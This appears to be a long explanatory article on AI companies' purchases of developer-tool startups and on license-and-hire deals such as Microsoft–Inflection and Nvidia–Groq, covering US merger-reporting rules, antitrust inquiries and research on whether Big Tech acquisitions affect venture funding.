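AI companies bought several other makers of developer tools in 2026. OpenAI bought Pierre and Astral, which makes free tools for Python programmers. Meta bought Conductor, an app that lets an engineer run several coding agents at once, and the news came out on the same day as the Pierre deal.

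Pierre and Conductor both had revenue, so they are not further examples of a company like Bun. Pierre charged for code storage, and one of its customers, the AI startup Lovable, had used the service to cut the delay in retrieving code by about 70%. Conductor had paying subscribers, according to *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026). The buyers did not disclose either price. The deals do confirm that AI companies want developer tools and the people who make them.

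| Startup | Buyer | Revenue before the sale | Plans for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Anthropic | None | Stays open source, with the same team developing it in public |
| Pierre | OpenAI | Paid code storage | Free libraries stay open source; storage features go into OpenAI's coding tool |
| Conductor | Meta | Subscriptions | Cloud service closes; desktop app gets updates until early 2027 |

Like Bun, Pierre gave developers free software. Alongside its paid storage service, it released Trees and Diffs, two libraries of code that developers can build into their own programs. Trees displays the folders in a software project, and Diffs shows which lines of code have changed. OpenAI had already used both in the interface of Codex, its coding tool, and has promised to keep them open source. It plans to build the paid service's features into Codex, a change that may suit OpenAI's customers better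 than Pierre's.

Conductor's users had the least time to adjust, with sixteen days to export their work. The company stopped accepting new customers on November 4, made its cloud service read-only on November 13 and closed it on November 20, after which it planned to delete their data. Subscribers got refunds, and existing paying users could keep the desktop app's premium features for free. The team was joining Meta Superintelligence Labs to build something new, so Meta had little reason to keep the old product running.

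A buyer that uses the startup's tool in its own product has a better reason to maintain it. Anthropic would damage Claude Code if it neglected Bun, and that dependence probably protects Bun's users more than any promise in the announcement. But it protects them mainly where their needs match Anthropic's. A company that uses Bun to run a web server may now have its requests handled after those of the Claude Code team.

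An open-source license gives users some further protection. Bun uses the MIT license, which lets anyone copy the code and develop a separate version. TensorZero's code remains available under a similar license, but its original team has stopped maintaining it. Someone else now has to fix any security flaws, and the license permits that work without providing any funding for it.

Since the sale, FactoryAI and OpenCode, which also built their coding agents with Bun, have depended on developers who work for a competitor. Sumner says Bun's relationship with Claude Code will be like that of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, with Chrome, but with more independence. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, because Node.js has run on V8 for years even though Google controls V8. But Anthropic competes more directly with the makers of other coding agents than Google does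 with most companies that use Node.js.

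## Deals that license the technology and hire the team

The sales of Bun, Pierre and Conductor were ordinary acquisitions. Since 2024, large technology companies have also used license-and-hire deals, in which they hire an AI startup's founders and main engineers and pay to license its technology without buying the company. Many lawyers call this a reverse acquihire. Such a deal can bring investors billions of dollars, and the companies usually don't report it to US competition authorities, though they would report an acquisition of the same size.

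### Which acquisitions companies must report

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a US law from 1914, prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce it. Before 1976, companies didn't have to tell them about a deal in advance, so the agencies often found out only after the businesses had combined and were hard to separate.

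The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait thirty days before closing. If the agency reviewing the deal is worried, it can make a "second request" for many more documents and for testimony. The companies must wait another thirty days after supplying them.

Whether a deal is large enough that companies must report it depends on its price and on their size. According to Broughman and colleagues, companies in 2025 had to report a deal above $126.4 million if one of them had at least $252.9 million in annual sales or assets and the other had at least $25.3 million. They had to report any deal above $505.8 million, whatever their size. The $126.4 million threshold rose to $133.9 million in February 2026, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector*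 (2026).

A startup with no sales and less than $25.3 million in assets could therefore have sold for $500 million in 2025 without either company reporting it. If Bun had about $17 million in the bank, as the previous section estimated, Anthropic could have paid $400 million for it without a filing. The agencies can still challenge such a deal, even after it closes, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that they rarely do.

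### Why the agencies left startups alone until 2020

In the ten years to 2020, companies reported an average of 1,687 deals a year, and the agencies made second requests in about 3% of them. The agencies almost never went to court over a startup. An American Antitrust Institute study, cited by Broughman and colleagues, examined 200 purchases that large technology companies made in data processing and related services between 2001 and 2017. The agencies challenged one, Google's purchase of ITA Software.

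A startup with no revenue presents three difficulties for a merger case. Such cases traditionally begin with market shares, and a young company has a small share or none. Many startups also give their products away, so the agencies cannot use the usual evidence of harm, a higher price. Technology also changes so quickly that it is hard to say which companies compete with each other.

The agencies then brought fourteen challenges to startup deals from 2020 to 2023, up from three from 2012 to 2019. (The second section gives five for the earlier period because it includes 2011.) Startup deals rose from 2.0% to 15.2% of significant merger investigations. The change began late in the first Trump administration and continued under President Biden, whose appointees believed that large technology companies were buying startups to prevent future competition.

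Several buyers abandoned acquisitions over antitrust concerns. In January 2021, Visa dropped its purchase of the payments company Plaid, and Procter & Gamble dropped its purchase of the razor company Billie. Adobe and Figma abandoned their merger in December 2023, and Qualcomm dropped its purchase of Autotalks, which makes communication chips for cars, in March 2024. Wiz rejected Google's first offer in July 2024, reportedly because of antitrust risk, but Google later bought it.

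Antitrust agencies could often stop an acquisition by delaying it, even though they lost their cases against Meta's purchase of Within and Microsoft's purchase of Activision. Visa abandoned its purchase of Plaid a year after announcing it, saying it was confident of winning but that the case would take too long. Adobe and Figma called off their deal after fifteen months. A startup with no revenue and one year of runway would have run out of money by then.

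In December 2023, the drug company Sanofi abandoned a deal for an exclusive license to a drug from Maze Therapeutics after the FTC sued to block it. The FTC treats an exclusive patent license as a transfer of assets if it shuts out even the patent's owner, and companies must report such a transfer if it is large enough. The FTC does not treat a non-exclusive license this way, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others.

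### How a license-and-hire deal works

The deal usually has five steps:

1. The founders and main engineers resign from the startup together.
2. The large company hires them immediately.
3. It also pays the startup for a non-exclusive license to the technology.
4. The startup passes much of the fee on to its shareholders.
5. The startup continues with whoever is left.

In an acquisition, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares, but a license fee goes to the startup, which then needs a way to pass the money on to them. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, used part of its fee from Google to buy shares from its investors and employees. In 2025 Meta hired the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and paid the company about $14 billion for a 49% stake. Of that, $12.8 billion was to go to Scale's shareholders as a dividend. Although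 Meta bought shares rather than a license, Broughman and colleagues consider this a variant of the license-and-hire deal.

The split between the license fee and the new employees' pay matters a great deal to investors and to employees who aren't hired. Suppose a large company is willing to spend $200 million. If it buys the startup outright, an investor with 25% gets $50 million and an employee with 1% gets $2 million. In a license-and-hire deal, it might pay a $120 million fee and spend the other $80 million on pay for the twenty people it hires. Even if the startup distributes the entire fee to shareholders, the investor gets only $30 million, and an employee who stays behind gets $1.2 million. The founders also receive less for their shares, but their new pay can more than make up for it. Since the founders help negotiate the deal, their investors and colleagues have good reason to ask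 how the money was divided.

The startup keeps its technology but loses the people who were developing it. It can still license that technology, though Broughman and colleagues doubt that other companies would want it without the team. Customers may leave too. In a February 2026 letter to the FTC and the Justice Department, three U.S. senators wrote that Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks of Meta's investment. They added that Google, Scale's largest customer, cut ties because it now saw Scale as part of a competitor.

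### Six deals compared

The prices below come from press reports, and some are uncertain.

| Startup | Buyer and date | Price | Who left | The startup afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Founders and most of the 70 staff | Moved into a different business |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | Founders and about two-thirds of staff | Continued with the remaining third |
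| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and about 30 staff | Continued, partly on Google's money |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Both founders and research staff | Sold to Cognition within days |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $20 billion or $17 billion | Founder, president and other staff | Raising money to rebuild |
| Poolside | Nvidia, 2026 | $6 billion | 109 staff | Keeps the rights to its technology |

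Inflection developed AI models and a chatbot. Microsoft paid it $620 million for a license to its technology and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring of its team. Inflection used the money to pay its investors. Less than a year earlier, it had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to a September 2026 article by the National Association of Attorneys General. Microsoft's payments came to about half of that round, so unless Inflection had plenty of cash left, many investors would have lost money.

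Adept, which was building AI agents, also received far less than its valuation of more than $1 billion. Its founders were reportedly tired of raising money. Amazon did not disclose the fee, and it is unclear how much Adept's investors received.

Character.AI's investors did much better. Google paid 2.7 times the startup's $1 billion valuation. Investors who had bought in at that valuation would have received less than 2.7 times their money, because part of the fee funded the startup's continued operations, but this was still a good result for a company that wasn't acquired.

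Groq designs chips for inference (running trained AI models). Most early reports priced its deal with Nvidia at $20 billion, but Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. The difference might be the cost of hiring the staff, but neither company has explained it. Even $17 billion is more than double any valuation reported for Groq before the deal, so its investors probably did very well if most of the money reached them.

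Groq is still trying to compete after the deal. PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia’s $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026) reports that Groq announced a $350 million round in August 2026, in which Nvidia planned to take part. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* reports that Groq was raising $650 million. If Nvidia invests, Groq will depend partly on money from the company it was founded to challenge.

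The Next Web also reports that Nvidia paid to license what Poolside calls its model factory and hired 109 of Poolside's staff. The price works out at $55 million per person hired, compared with almost $15 million at DNNresearch. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Nvidia was also paying for technology that it could not have read about in a research paper.

The six startups are a poor guide to what a company with no revenue can expect, because several had customers and all had attracted a great deal of attention or money before the deal. They do show that investors can be paid without an acquisition, in amounts ranging from part of their original investment to a very large gain.

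### Windsurf's two deals in one week

Reuters reported on July 11, 2025, that Google had agreed to pay $2.4 billion in a deal with Windsurf, which developed an AI coding assistant. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and members of the research and development team, and it received a non-exclusive license to the technology. The deal was meant to improve the coding abilities of Google's model, Gemini.

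Most of the other employees remained at Windsurf without its founders. The company still had its product, and Google's license did not prevent another company from using the same technology. By July 15, Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, had acquired the rest of the company.

What an employee received depended on which company they ended up working for and how long they had been at Windsurf. The people Google hired got new jobs and pay. Those who stayed could receive part of the license fee only if they owned shares. Startup employees usually earn their shares over about four years and typically own none during their first year. When Cognition announced its purchase of Windsurf, it said that every employee, including those in their first year, would receive part of the proceeds and immediately own the shares they had earned by their work so far.

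The employees got these good terms only because a second buyer appeared within days. The first deal gave them no such protection. Cognition also had something to buy, because Windsurf had a working product and people to run it. A startup whose only asset is its research team has very little left to sell once that team leaves.

Windsurf complicates both sides of the legal argument about these deals. Google's license was non-exclusive, and the company it left behind was worth buying, but Windsurf lasted less than a week afterward as an independent competitor.

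### Did the companies have to report these deals?

Critics say that the companies should have reported license-and-hire deals as acquisitions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies must report large acquisitions of shares or assets.
2. They cannot avoid this by giving an acquisition another form.
3. They chose the license-and-hire form in order to avoid reporting.
4. In substance, they acquired the startup.

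Large acquisitions must be reported under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, and the fees in the table are all far above the threshold. Rule 801.90, one of the Act's regulations, requires the agencies to disregard any "device" that companies use to avoid their obligations, and to apply the Act "to the substance of the transaction". The FTC's test is whether the companies would have structured the deal the same way if they had not had to report it and wait.

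The companies' motives are harder to prove. Broughman and colleagues argue that the cost of a formal acquisition would have been trivial for deals of this size, so the companies can't have been trying to save time or money. They also cite a report that executives at Meta and Scale AI chose their deal's structure because they were worried about regulators. In March 2026, the FTC's top antitrust official said that such deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

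But a buyer may have other reasons not to acquire the company itself. It avoids taking on employees it doesn't need, customers it doesn't want to serve, and any lawsuits against the startup. It also saves time, which matters in AI because a delay of a few months can put a product behind its competitors. Citing speed as a reason is a problem, though, because part of the time saved is the waiting period, which the rule says companies may not set out to avoid.

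The hardest thing for the antitrust agencies to show is that an acquisition took place at all. The companies answer that the license is non-exclusive, the startup still exists and engineers are free to change jobs. A startup doesn't own its employees the way it owns its patents and computers. According to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has raised the question of when hiring a team amounts to acquiring assets. Even if the agencies ignore the form of a deal, they still have to identify assets or shares that changed hands.

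Critics reply that the agencies should look at the whole deal, which gives the large company the technology and the people who understand it, pays the investors, and leaves the startup much less able to compete. This is a persuasive description of what happened at Inflection but a less persuasive reading of the law, because the US rules have long treated non-exclusive licenses and ordinary hiring as not reportable. The law firm Mintz notes that there has been little litigation on this point, so either side could turn out to be right.

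Breaking the reporting rule is also cheap. The maximum fine in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or $19.4 million for a full year, which is about 0.1% of the lower price reported for Groq. Nvidia might reasonably have paid that much to get the technology a few months sooner. A company that breaks the rule many times risks more. The Justice Department said the maximum penalty in a 2025 case against the investment firm KKR was over $650 million.

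### Do these deals harm competition?

A deal can be illegal even if the companies didn't have to report it, as WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) points out. To win under Section 7, an agency would have to show that the arrangement counts as an acquisition and may substantially lessen competition.

With a startup, that means predicting what the company would have become. The article by the National Association of Attorneys General discusses two cases that could help. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court looked beyond a coal company's past production because the company had few uncommitted reserves left and would be a weaker competitor in future. The same reasoning could work in reverse for a startup whose sales understate its prospects. In *Illumina* (2023), an appeals court accepted that companies developing cancer tests were already competing,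 although only one had begun to sell a test. An AI startup with no revenue could likewise be a competitor.

The article also gives arguments for these deals. A license can bring technology to more customers than the startup would have reached, and engineers may get more done at a company with more computers. The startup might also have failed anyway. To decide between these possibilities, a court would want to see the startup's finances and plans, and what the buyer's executives said about it in private. The FTC had documents like this in its case against Facebook's purchase of Instagram, including one in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "what we're really buying is time". The FTC still lost, because the judge found that by the time of the trial Facebook and Instagram were competing with TikTok and YouTube.

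The evidence of harm is much stronger for Groq than for Inflection. In March 2026, two U.S. senators wrote to Nvidia's chief executive that the company controlled roughly 90% of the market for high-end data center GPUs, the chips most used for AI. Groq sold a different kind of chip that it said was up to ten times more energy-efficient for running language models. OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips, but the talks ended after Groq's deal with Nvidia, and OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. By March, Nvidia had announced a processor that used Groq's technology.

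Nvidia's customers may benefit from that processor, and Groq might never have sold enough chips to threaten Nvidia. But Nvidia, already dominant, hired the leaders of a company that was trying to win its customers, and at least one of those customers then stopped talking to Groq. Inflection, by contrast, sold for a sixth of its valuation, which suggests that investors no longer expected it to become a serious rival.

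Three European authorities have found that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the license, was a merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could review the deal, then cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Germany's competition authority could not review the deal because Inflection did very little business in Germany. The deal was also below the EU's thresholds, and the European Commission took no action.

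The Next Web suggests that licensing a startup's technology and then hiring its staff does not obviously count as a merger under EU rules. The European Commission's finding on Inflection suggests that it can. Rulings like this don't bind US courts, but they weaken the claim that such a deal can't be a merger because the startup still exists. Investors can take some comfort, since an authority that treats the deal as a merger may still approve it.

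### The US inquiries since 2024

In June 2024, the FTC opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review. A month later, it began an informal inquiry into the Adept deal. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. Deals of this kind kept getting larger despite the investigations.

In January 2026, Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine license-and-hire deals to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He did not think a single rule could cover them all. In the February letter, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal called the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals "de facto mergers" and urged the agencies to block or reverse any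 that broke the law. Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia in the March letter why it had licensed Groq's technology instead of buying the company, and whether it had done so to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

The agencies are also considering whether to change the reporting rules. In March, the FTC and the Justice Department issued the *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), which says that some unreported deals have had "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". It asks whether the rules should cover license-and-hire deals and some non-exclusive licenses.

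Writing such a rule would be difficult. Companies license software to each other and hire each other's employees every day, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that a badly drawn rule could require many reports about ordinary business. The rule could cover only a license and a group hiring that happen together, above a minimum price and number of people. But companies could then avoid it by separating the two by a few months or hiring one person fewer than the minimum.

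In *Comment for the Record*, written for the technology trade association NetChoice, Hedger (2026) argues that the agencies would exceed their authority if they widened the rules through informal "clarifications". He also proposes a shorter reporting form for purchases of startups with little or no US revenue. This would make it cheaper to sell the startups most likely to have been built for a sale, but revenue is a poor guide to whether a startup could have become a competitor.

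Any new rule could also be challenged in court. In February 2026, a federal judge threw out the FTC's expanded reporting form because the agency had not shown that its benefits outweighed its costs. The FTC has appealed.

Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC had become better at finding out about these deals before they closed. He also said that companies no longer needed such deals, because the FTC would not hold up a lawful acquisition. "Stop trying to come up with clever ways to get around the antitrust laws," he said. He was less worried about companies buying AI startups to shut them down, because language model developers compete so intensely that a buyer is more likely to want the technology for its own products.

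The most important case so far became public on September 9, 2026, when the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid review. The investigation began soon after the deal, and the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, citing Bloomberg, says the questions about Groq are now part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began in 2024.

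The department had not reached a conclusion by the time of the report. It could seek a fine but, according to the New York Times, was unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Reuters reported that Nvidia defended the deal as good for innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia took a license instead of buying the company.

### How a ruling would change what investors expect

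A decision that companies must report license-and-hire deals might do most investors little harm. About 97% of reported deals in the decade to 2020 cleared without a second request for information, usually within thirty days. If large companies had to report either way, they would have less reason to avoid an ordinary acquisition. Investors and employees might both prefer an ordinary acquisition, in which every shareholder is paid from the same sale.

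A ruling that some of these deals are illegal would do more damage. In the second section's example, the investor's expected proceeds fell from $19 million to $14 million if the authorities blocked half of the $2 billion sales and those startups closed. Suppose a startup whose sale is blocked can instead make a license-and-hire deal that brings the investor $300 million, compared with $500 million from the sale. A 1% chance of $300 million adds $3 million, which raises the expected proceeds to $17 million. If the courts also ruled out these deals, the expected proceeds would fall back to $14 million. That is still just above the $12.5 million the fund needs to cover its fees, but only if the investor's guesses about every other outcome are right.

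The loss would vary by startup. A company whose technology competes with Nvidia's would lose its richest potential buyer, but one like Bun, whose tool did not compete with its buyer's products, would lose little.

A ruling in the companies' favor would confirm that even a dominant company can pay a startup's investors without a merger review. Investors might then value startups with only one or two likely buyers more highly. But founders would also find it easier to negotiate deals in which most of the money goes to the people who leave. Investors could respond by asking for contracts that treat a large license and the founders' departure as a sale, so that their liquidation preferences apply to the license fee.

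## Whether acquisitions by large companies bring in more venture funding

If courts ruled out license-and-hire deals, investors would lose one way of getting paid and would probably fund fewer startups. In a law review article, Barnett (2024) applies the same reasoning to ordinary acquisitions, and argues that when established companies buy startups, investors can turn technology into money. This draws venture capital into technology markets and encourages people to start companies. On this view, a purchase by Google is good news for the backers of similar startups because it shows that somebody will pay for such companies.

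Some venture capitalists report the opposite. Albert Wenger, an early investor in Twitter, has said that the kill zone, an area of business that investors avoid because a dominant company is active there, is "a real thing". Investors might understandably fear a dominant competitor, but it is less clear why its acquisitions would deter them, since they receive much of the money. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) offers an explanation.

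### How expecting a sale can lower the price

Their argument is about platforms such as social networks, which become more useful as more people join. Most people wait to see what a few enthusiasts choose. The enthusiasts care about quality, but they learn a product in depth, so switching takes them a lot of effort. If they expect the dominant platform to buy a newcomer and soon add its best features, they have little reason to switch. The newcomer then attracts fewer enthusiasts, and so fewer ordinary users. This lowers its stand-alone value, which is the least its owners would accept in a sale.

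Suppose a platform with no competitor would earn $200 million. If a newcomer stays independent and wins over the enthusiasts, the platform earns $120 million and the newcomer $40 million. Buying the newcomer is then worth $80 million to the platform, and the newcomer's owners would give up $40 million by selling, so if the two sides split the difference, it sells for $60 million.

Now suppose the enthusiasts expect a sale and don't switch. If the talks failed, the newcomer would earn only $10 million and the platform $150 million. The newcomer is now worth $50 million to the platform and $10 million to its owners, and it sells for $30 million. If investors need an average price of $40 million to cover their failures, they would fund the newcomer in the first case but not in this one.

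The founder could promise never to sell, but few would believe it, because selling pays better than competing. A law against such purchases would make the promise believable, but Kamepalli and colleagues don't recommend a complete ban, because some users would never get the better technology. They are more confident about making platforms interoperable, so that people on a new platform can still reach everyone on the old one.

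The argument applies best to a startup that has to take users away from its eventual buyer. It fits Bun poorly, because developers could benefit from Bun without waiting for everyone else to adopt it, and its license let them keep using the code no matter who bought the company. It doesn't fit DNNresearch at all, because it had no users to lose. A startup with no revenue and no plan for any also has little value as an independent company to lose.

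A version of the argument still applies to such startups, because expecting one company to buy a startup can lower a rival's bid. Suppose only Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, could use a certain advertising tool. If people expect Google to buy it, fewer of them will try Bing. The tool is then worth less to Microsoft, which bids less for it, so Google can pay less too.

### Nine purchases by Google and Facebook

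To test their model, Kamepalli and colleagues looked at the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018, including WhatsApp and DoubleClick. They assumed that investors took each purchase as a sign that the authorities would allow others like it. They used business descriptions to find startups similar to each acquired company, then measured those startups' share of all early-stage venture funding for software.

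In the three years after a purchase, that share fell by more than 40% in dollars and more than 20% in number of deals. After 178 other software acquisitions of over $500 million, the dollar share rose by more than 40% and the number of deals hardly changed.

The contrast is striking, but nine purchases is a small sample, and the number of deals was already falling before them. The comparison with other buyers is also less reliable than it looks, because when the researchers put all the acquisitions into a single regression, funding fell after the other buyers' purchases too, although by less. They call their evidence suggestive and say it is too early to base antitrust policy on it.

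A simpler explanation for the fall is that investors may have funded several similar startups in the hope that Google would buy one of them. Once Google chose, the others lost their most likely buyer. Funding would then fall because investors had been counting on an acquisition, even if no enthusiasts held back. Kamepalli and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding the startups most similar to the one acquired, and funding for the rest still fell. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a startup can lose its best buyer without being a near copy of the acquired company.

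### Two studies that found a rise

In *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, Bauer and Prado describe a much larger study they published in 2022. It covers 32,367 venture deals worldwide from 2010 to 2020 and 392 acquisitions of startups by Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. They divided the technology industry into segments and tested whether venture activity in a segment changed after one of the five companies bought a startup there.

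One study found that the number of venture deals in a segment was 4.74% higher in the first quarter after a large company's acquisition, 7.04% higher in the second and 6.10% higher in the third, according to a summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The effect then faded, and the study found no lasting change in either direction.

An earlier version, *Kill Zones?* (Prado, 2021), reported a larger figure, a 30.7% rise in funding for US startups in the segment over the four quarters after an acquisition. Bauer and Prado repeat this figure and add that the number of deals worldwide rose by 20.1% over four quarters. That 20.1% is probably the sum of the quarterly effects, since the first three add up to almost 18%. If so, an acquisition brings in extra deals equal to about a fifth of one quarter's total, or only about 5% of a year's.

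A second method, which compared segments that had the same history of acquisitions up to the latest one, gave weaker support. The rise was clear in the worldwide data, but the results for the US and Europe separately were patchy. Bauer and Prado attribute this to purchases in one region encouraging investors in others. They also found that the first acquisition in a segment had a larger effect than later ones, which makes sense if investors learn from it that an exit exists.

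Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, found a larger and longer rise in venture funding. They compared 750 US startups acquired between 2014 and 2016 with 1,825 that were still independent at the end of 2016, and gave each independent startup an imaginary sale date. They used business descriptions to define a niche of similar companies around each startup, then tracked venture funding in the niche from four years before the sale to six years after. They left out independent startups that closely resembled an acquired one, because the acquisition might have affected their funding too.

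Jin and colleagues report that acquisitions roughly tripled venture investment in the niche, but this figure exaggerates the change because of how they handled niches with no funding. They added one dollar to each year's total and took the logarithm, so a niche that goes from nothing to a single $7 million round counts as growing seven-million-fold. The chance that a new startup in the niche would raise money in a given year rose by about 7 percentage points, which alone could produce most of the tripling.

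The number of funding rounds is a better guide, and it rose by about 45%. But the main type of regression shows a rise only when the researchers adjust for differences between the niches, such as how much funding they already had. A second method shows a rise with or without the adjustment.

Jin and colleagues also conclude that purchases by the five largest technology companies have a similar effect to other purchases. Their data can't really show this, because only 27 of the 750 acquisitions were by those companies, and the estimate for those 27 is compatible with anything from a substantial fall in funding to a much bigger rise. The study also leaves out seed rounds, when many startups with no revenue raise their first money.

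### Two studies that found a fall

Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (*Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, 2023) examined several hundred acquisitions by the same five companies that Bauer and Prado studied. They found a clear negative effect on venture investment that weakened over time. They link this change to growing competition among the five, whose products and technologies were becoming more alike.

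*Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, published by Koski, Kässi and Braesemann in January 2026, is the most recent study and covers the longest period. They sorted technology companies into 744 product categories and recorded the year in which Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or IBM first bought a company in each category between 2002 and 2021. They compared the categories where this happened with others in the same industry that had been growing at a similar rate.

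In the five years after the first purchase, the rate of new companies entering the category fell by more than 20% relative to the comparison group, in both the US and the EU. EU venture funding fell by 56% on the same basis. In the US categories the researchers could follow for longest, funding was significantly below the comparison group's from the fifth year onward.

The main weakness of this study is that large companies tend to buy into busy markets. In the US, before the first purchase, the categories they chose already had far more funding than the comparison group. In the group with the longest record, this lead was already shrinking between the third and second years before the purchase. A category cooling after a boom would show much the same pattern.

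Koski and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the data cover many technologies over twenty years. But that variety doesn't rule it out if large companies tend to buy at the same stage in each technology's life. The researchers are more open to what they call "exit-fulfillment", in which investors lose interest because the best-placed startup has already taken the exit they hoped for. They say this is hard to distinguish from a kill zone, since both reduce funding for the remaining startups.

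### Why the studies disagree

The studies ask different questions, even though each one compares venture funding before and after an acquisition.

| Study | Acquisitions | Definition of a market | Longest time after the purchase | Effect on venture funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamepalli and colleagues | 9 large purchases by Google and Facebook | Startups with similar descriptions | 3 years | Fall |
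| Bauer and Prado | 392 by five technology companies | Industry segments | About a year | Rise that fades |
| Jin and colleagues | 750 by buyers of all kinds | Startups with similar descriptions | 6 years | Rise |
| Koski and colleagues | First purchase in each category by six technology companies | 744 product categories | 10 years | Fall |

Timing can explain some of the differences between these results. An acquisition attracts attention, so investors may rush to fund similar startups in the next few months. Over the following years, funding may fall because the buyer builds the technology into its own products and becomes harder to compete with, or because the other startups cannot find buyers. Bauer and Prado would then be measuring the early rise in funding, and Koski and colleagues the later decline.

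The choice of buyers might explain why Jin and colleagues find a rise over six years, but timing can't. Most of the companies in their sample sold to ordinary buyers. When a medium-sized software company buys a startup, investors learn that there is demand for the technology without having to worry that a dominant platform has become stronger.

A study's results depend on how it defines a market, because an acquisition can hurt the acquired startup's closest competitors while helping companies that do related work. Kamepalli and colleagues found a fall of 67% when they counted only the most similar startups, and 43% with their loosest definition. A study that uses broad segments could miss a fall like this if other startups in the segment gained.

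The choice of comparison group can also change the result. If an acquisition encourages investors to fund startups in neighboring markets, a study that uses those markets for comparison will understate the rise in funding. Jin and colleagues excluded about two-thirds of their possible comparison startups for this reason. But the ones they kept were in much quieter niches than the acquired startups, with about a third as much earlier funding, and funding in those niches may develop differently even without an acquisition.

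Venture funding seems fairly likely to rise briefly after a large company buys a startup. The evidence for a lasting fall is weaker, because the markets may already have been cooling for other reasons.

For an investor in a startup built to be sold, the number of remaining buyers probably matters more than the average effect. Kamepalli and colleagues point out that if only one platform could use a product, the other startups making it have nobody to sell to once that platform buys one of them. If several platforms compete, those that missed out may bid harder for the remaining startups. This is consistent with the improvement that Gugler and colleagues found as the largest companies became more alike, and with the recent market for developer tools, where OpenAI bought Astral and Pierre after Anthropic had bought Bun.

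### A simulated ban on acquisitions

All of these studies measure the effect of one more acquisition when startups can generally be sold. Investors in the comparison markets could still hope to find buyers for their startups, so the results don't show what would happen if that hope disappeared.

*Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets* (Eisfeld, 2025) estimates this with a model of companies that sell software to businesses. In the model, an acquisition changes how much competition new startups will face and raises their hopes of being bought. Eisfeld fitted the model to data on real products and then simulated different rules.

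Banning all acquisitions of startups reduced the number of new entrants by about 16% in the average market. Blocking only the high-priced purchases by established companies slightly increased it. The ban in Eisfeld (2024), an earlier version, reduced entry by 8% to 20% in some markets, and that is the origin of the "as much as 20 percent" in HEC Lausanne's *Is it time to rethink Big Tech's acquisition model?*

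If the model is right, about five in six startups would still enter a market in which they could never be bought. The rest would presumably include most startups with no revenue plan, which would have no other way to repay their investors. No country has tried banning these acquisitions, so nobody can check the simulation against a real ban.

The difference between the two simulated rules may matter more than the 16%. It suggests that most of the encouragement to start companies comes from small acquisitions, while some of the biggest acquisitions discourage people from starting them. This is awkward for venture funds, which make most of their money from expensive sales.

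### When antitrust enforcement changed

Changes in antitrust enforcement also provide evidence, because they can alter a startup's prospects for reasons unrelated to the startup. In 2013 the US Justice Department closed four of its seven antitrust field offices, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Dallas and Philadelphia, to save money. In *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments*, Zhang (2024) used data on 10,444 startups from 2008 to 2017 to compare those that were now farther from the nearest office with those whose distance had not changed.

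Venture investment in an affected startup fell by 17% a year relative to unaffected startups. The number of startups receiving venture money for the first time fell by 11.8% in the affected states. Startups near the closed offices also became 2.1 percentage points less likely to reach an exit. Most of this decline came from fewer IPOs, and the change in acquisitions was too small to distinguish from zero.

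These results suggest that some antitrust enforcement helps venture funding, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when an agency blocks the sale of a startup. The field offices mainly investigated price-fixing and attempts by powerful companies to shut out competitors, and handled mergers only when they had staff to spare. Zhang attributes the fall in investment to startups near a closed office having less protection from bullying by larger companies. The results support this explanation, since the fall was concentrated in industries with a few dominant companies.

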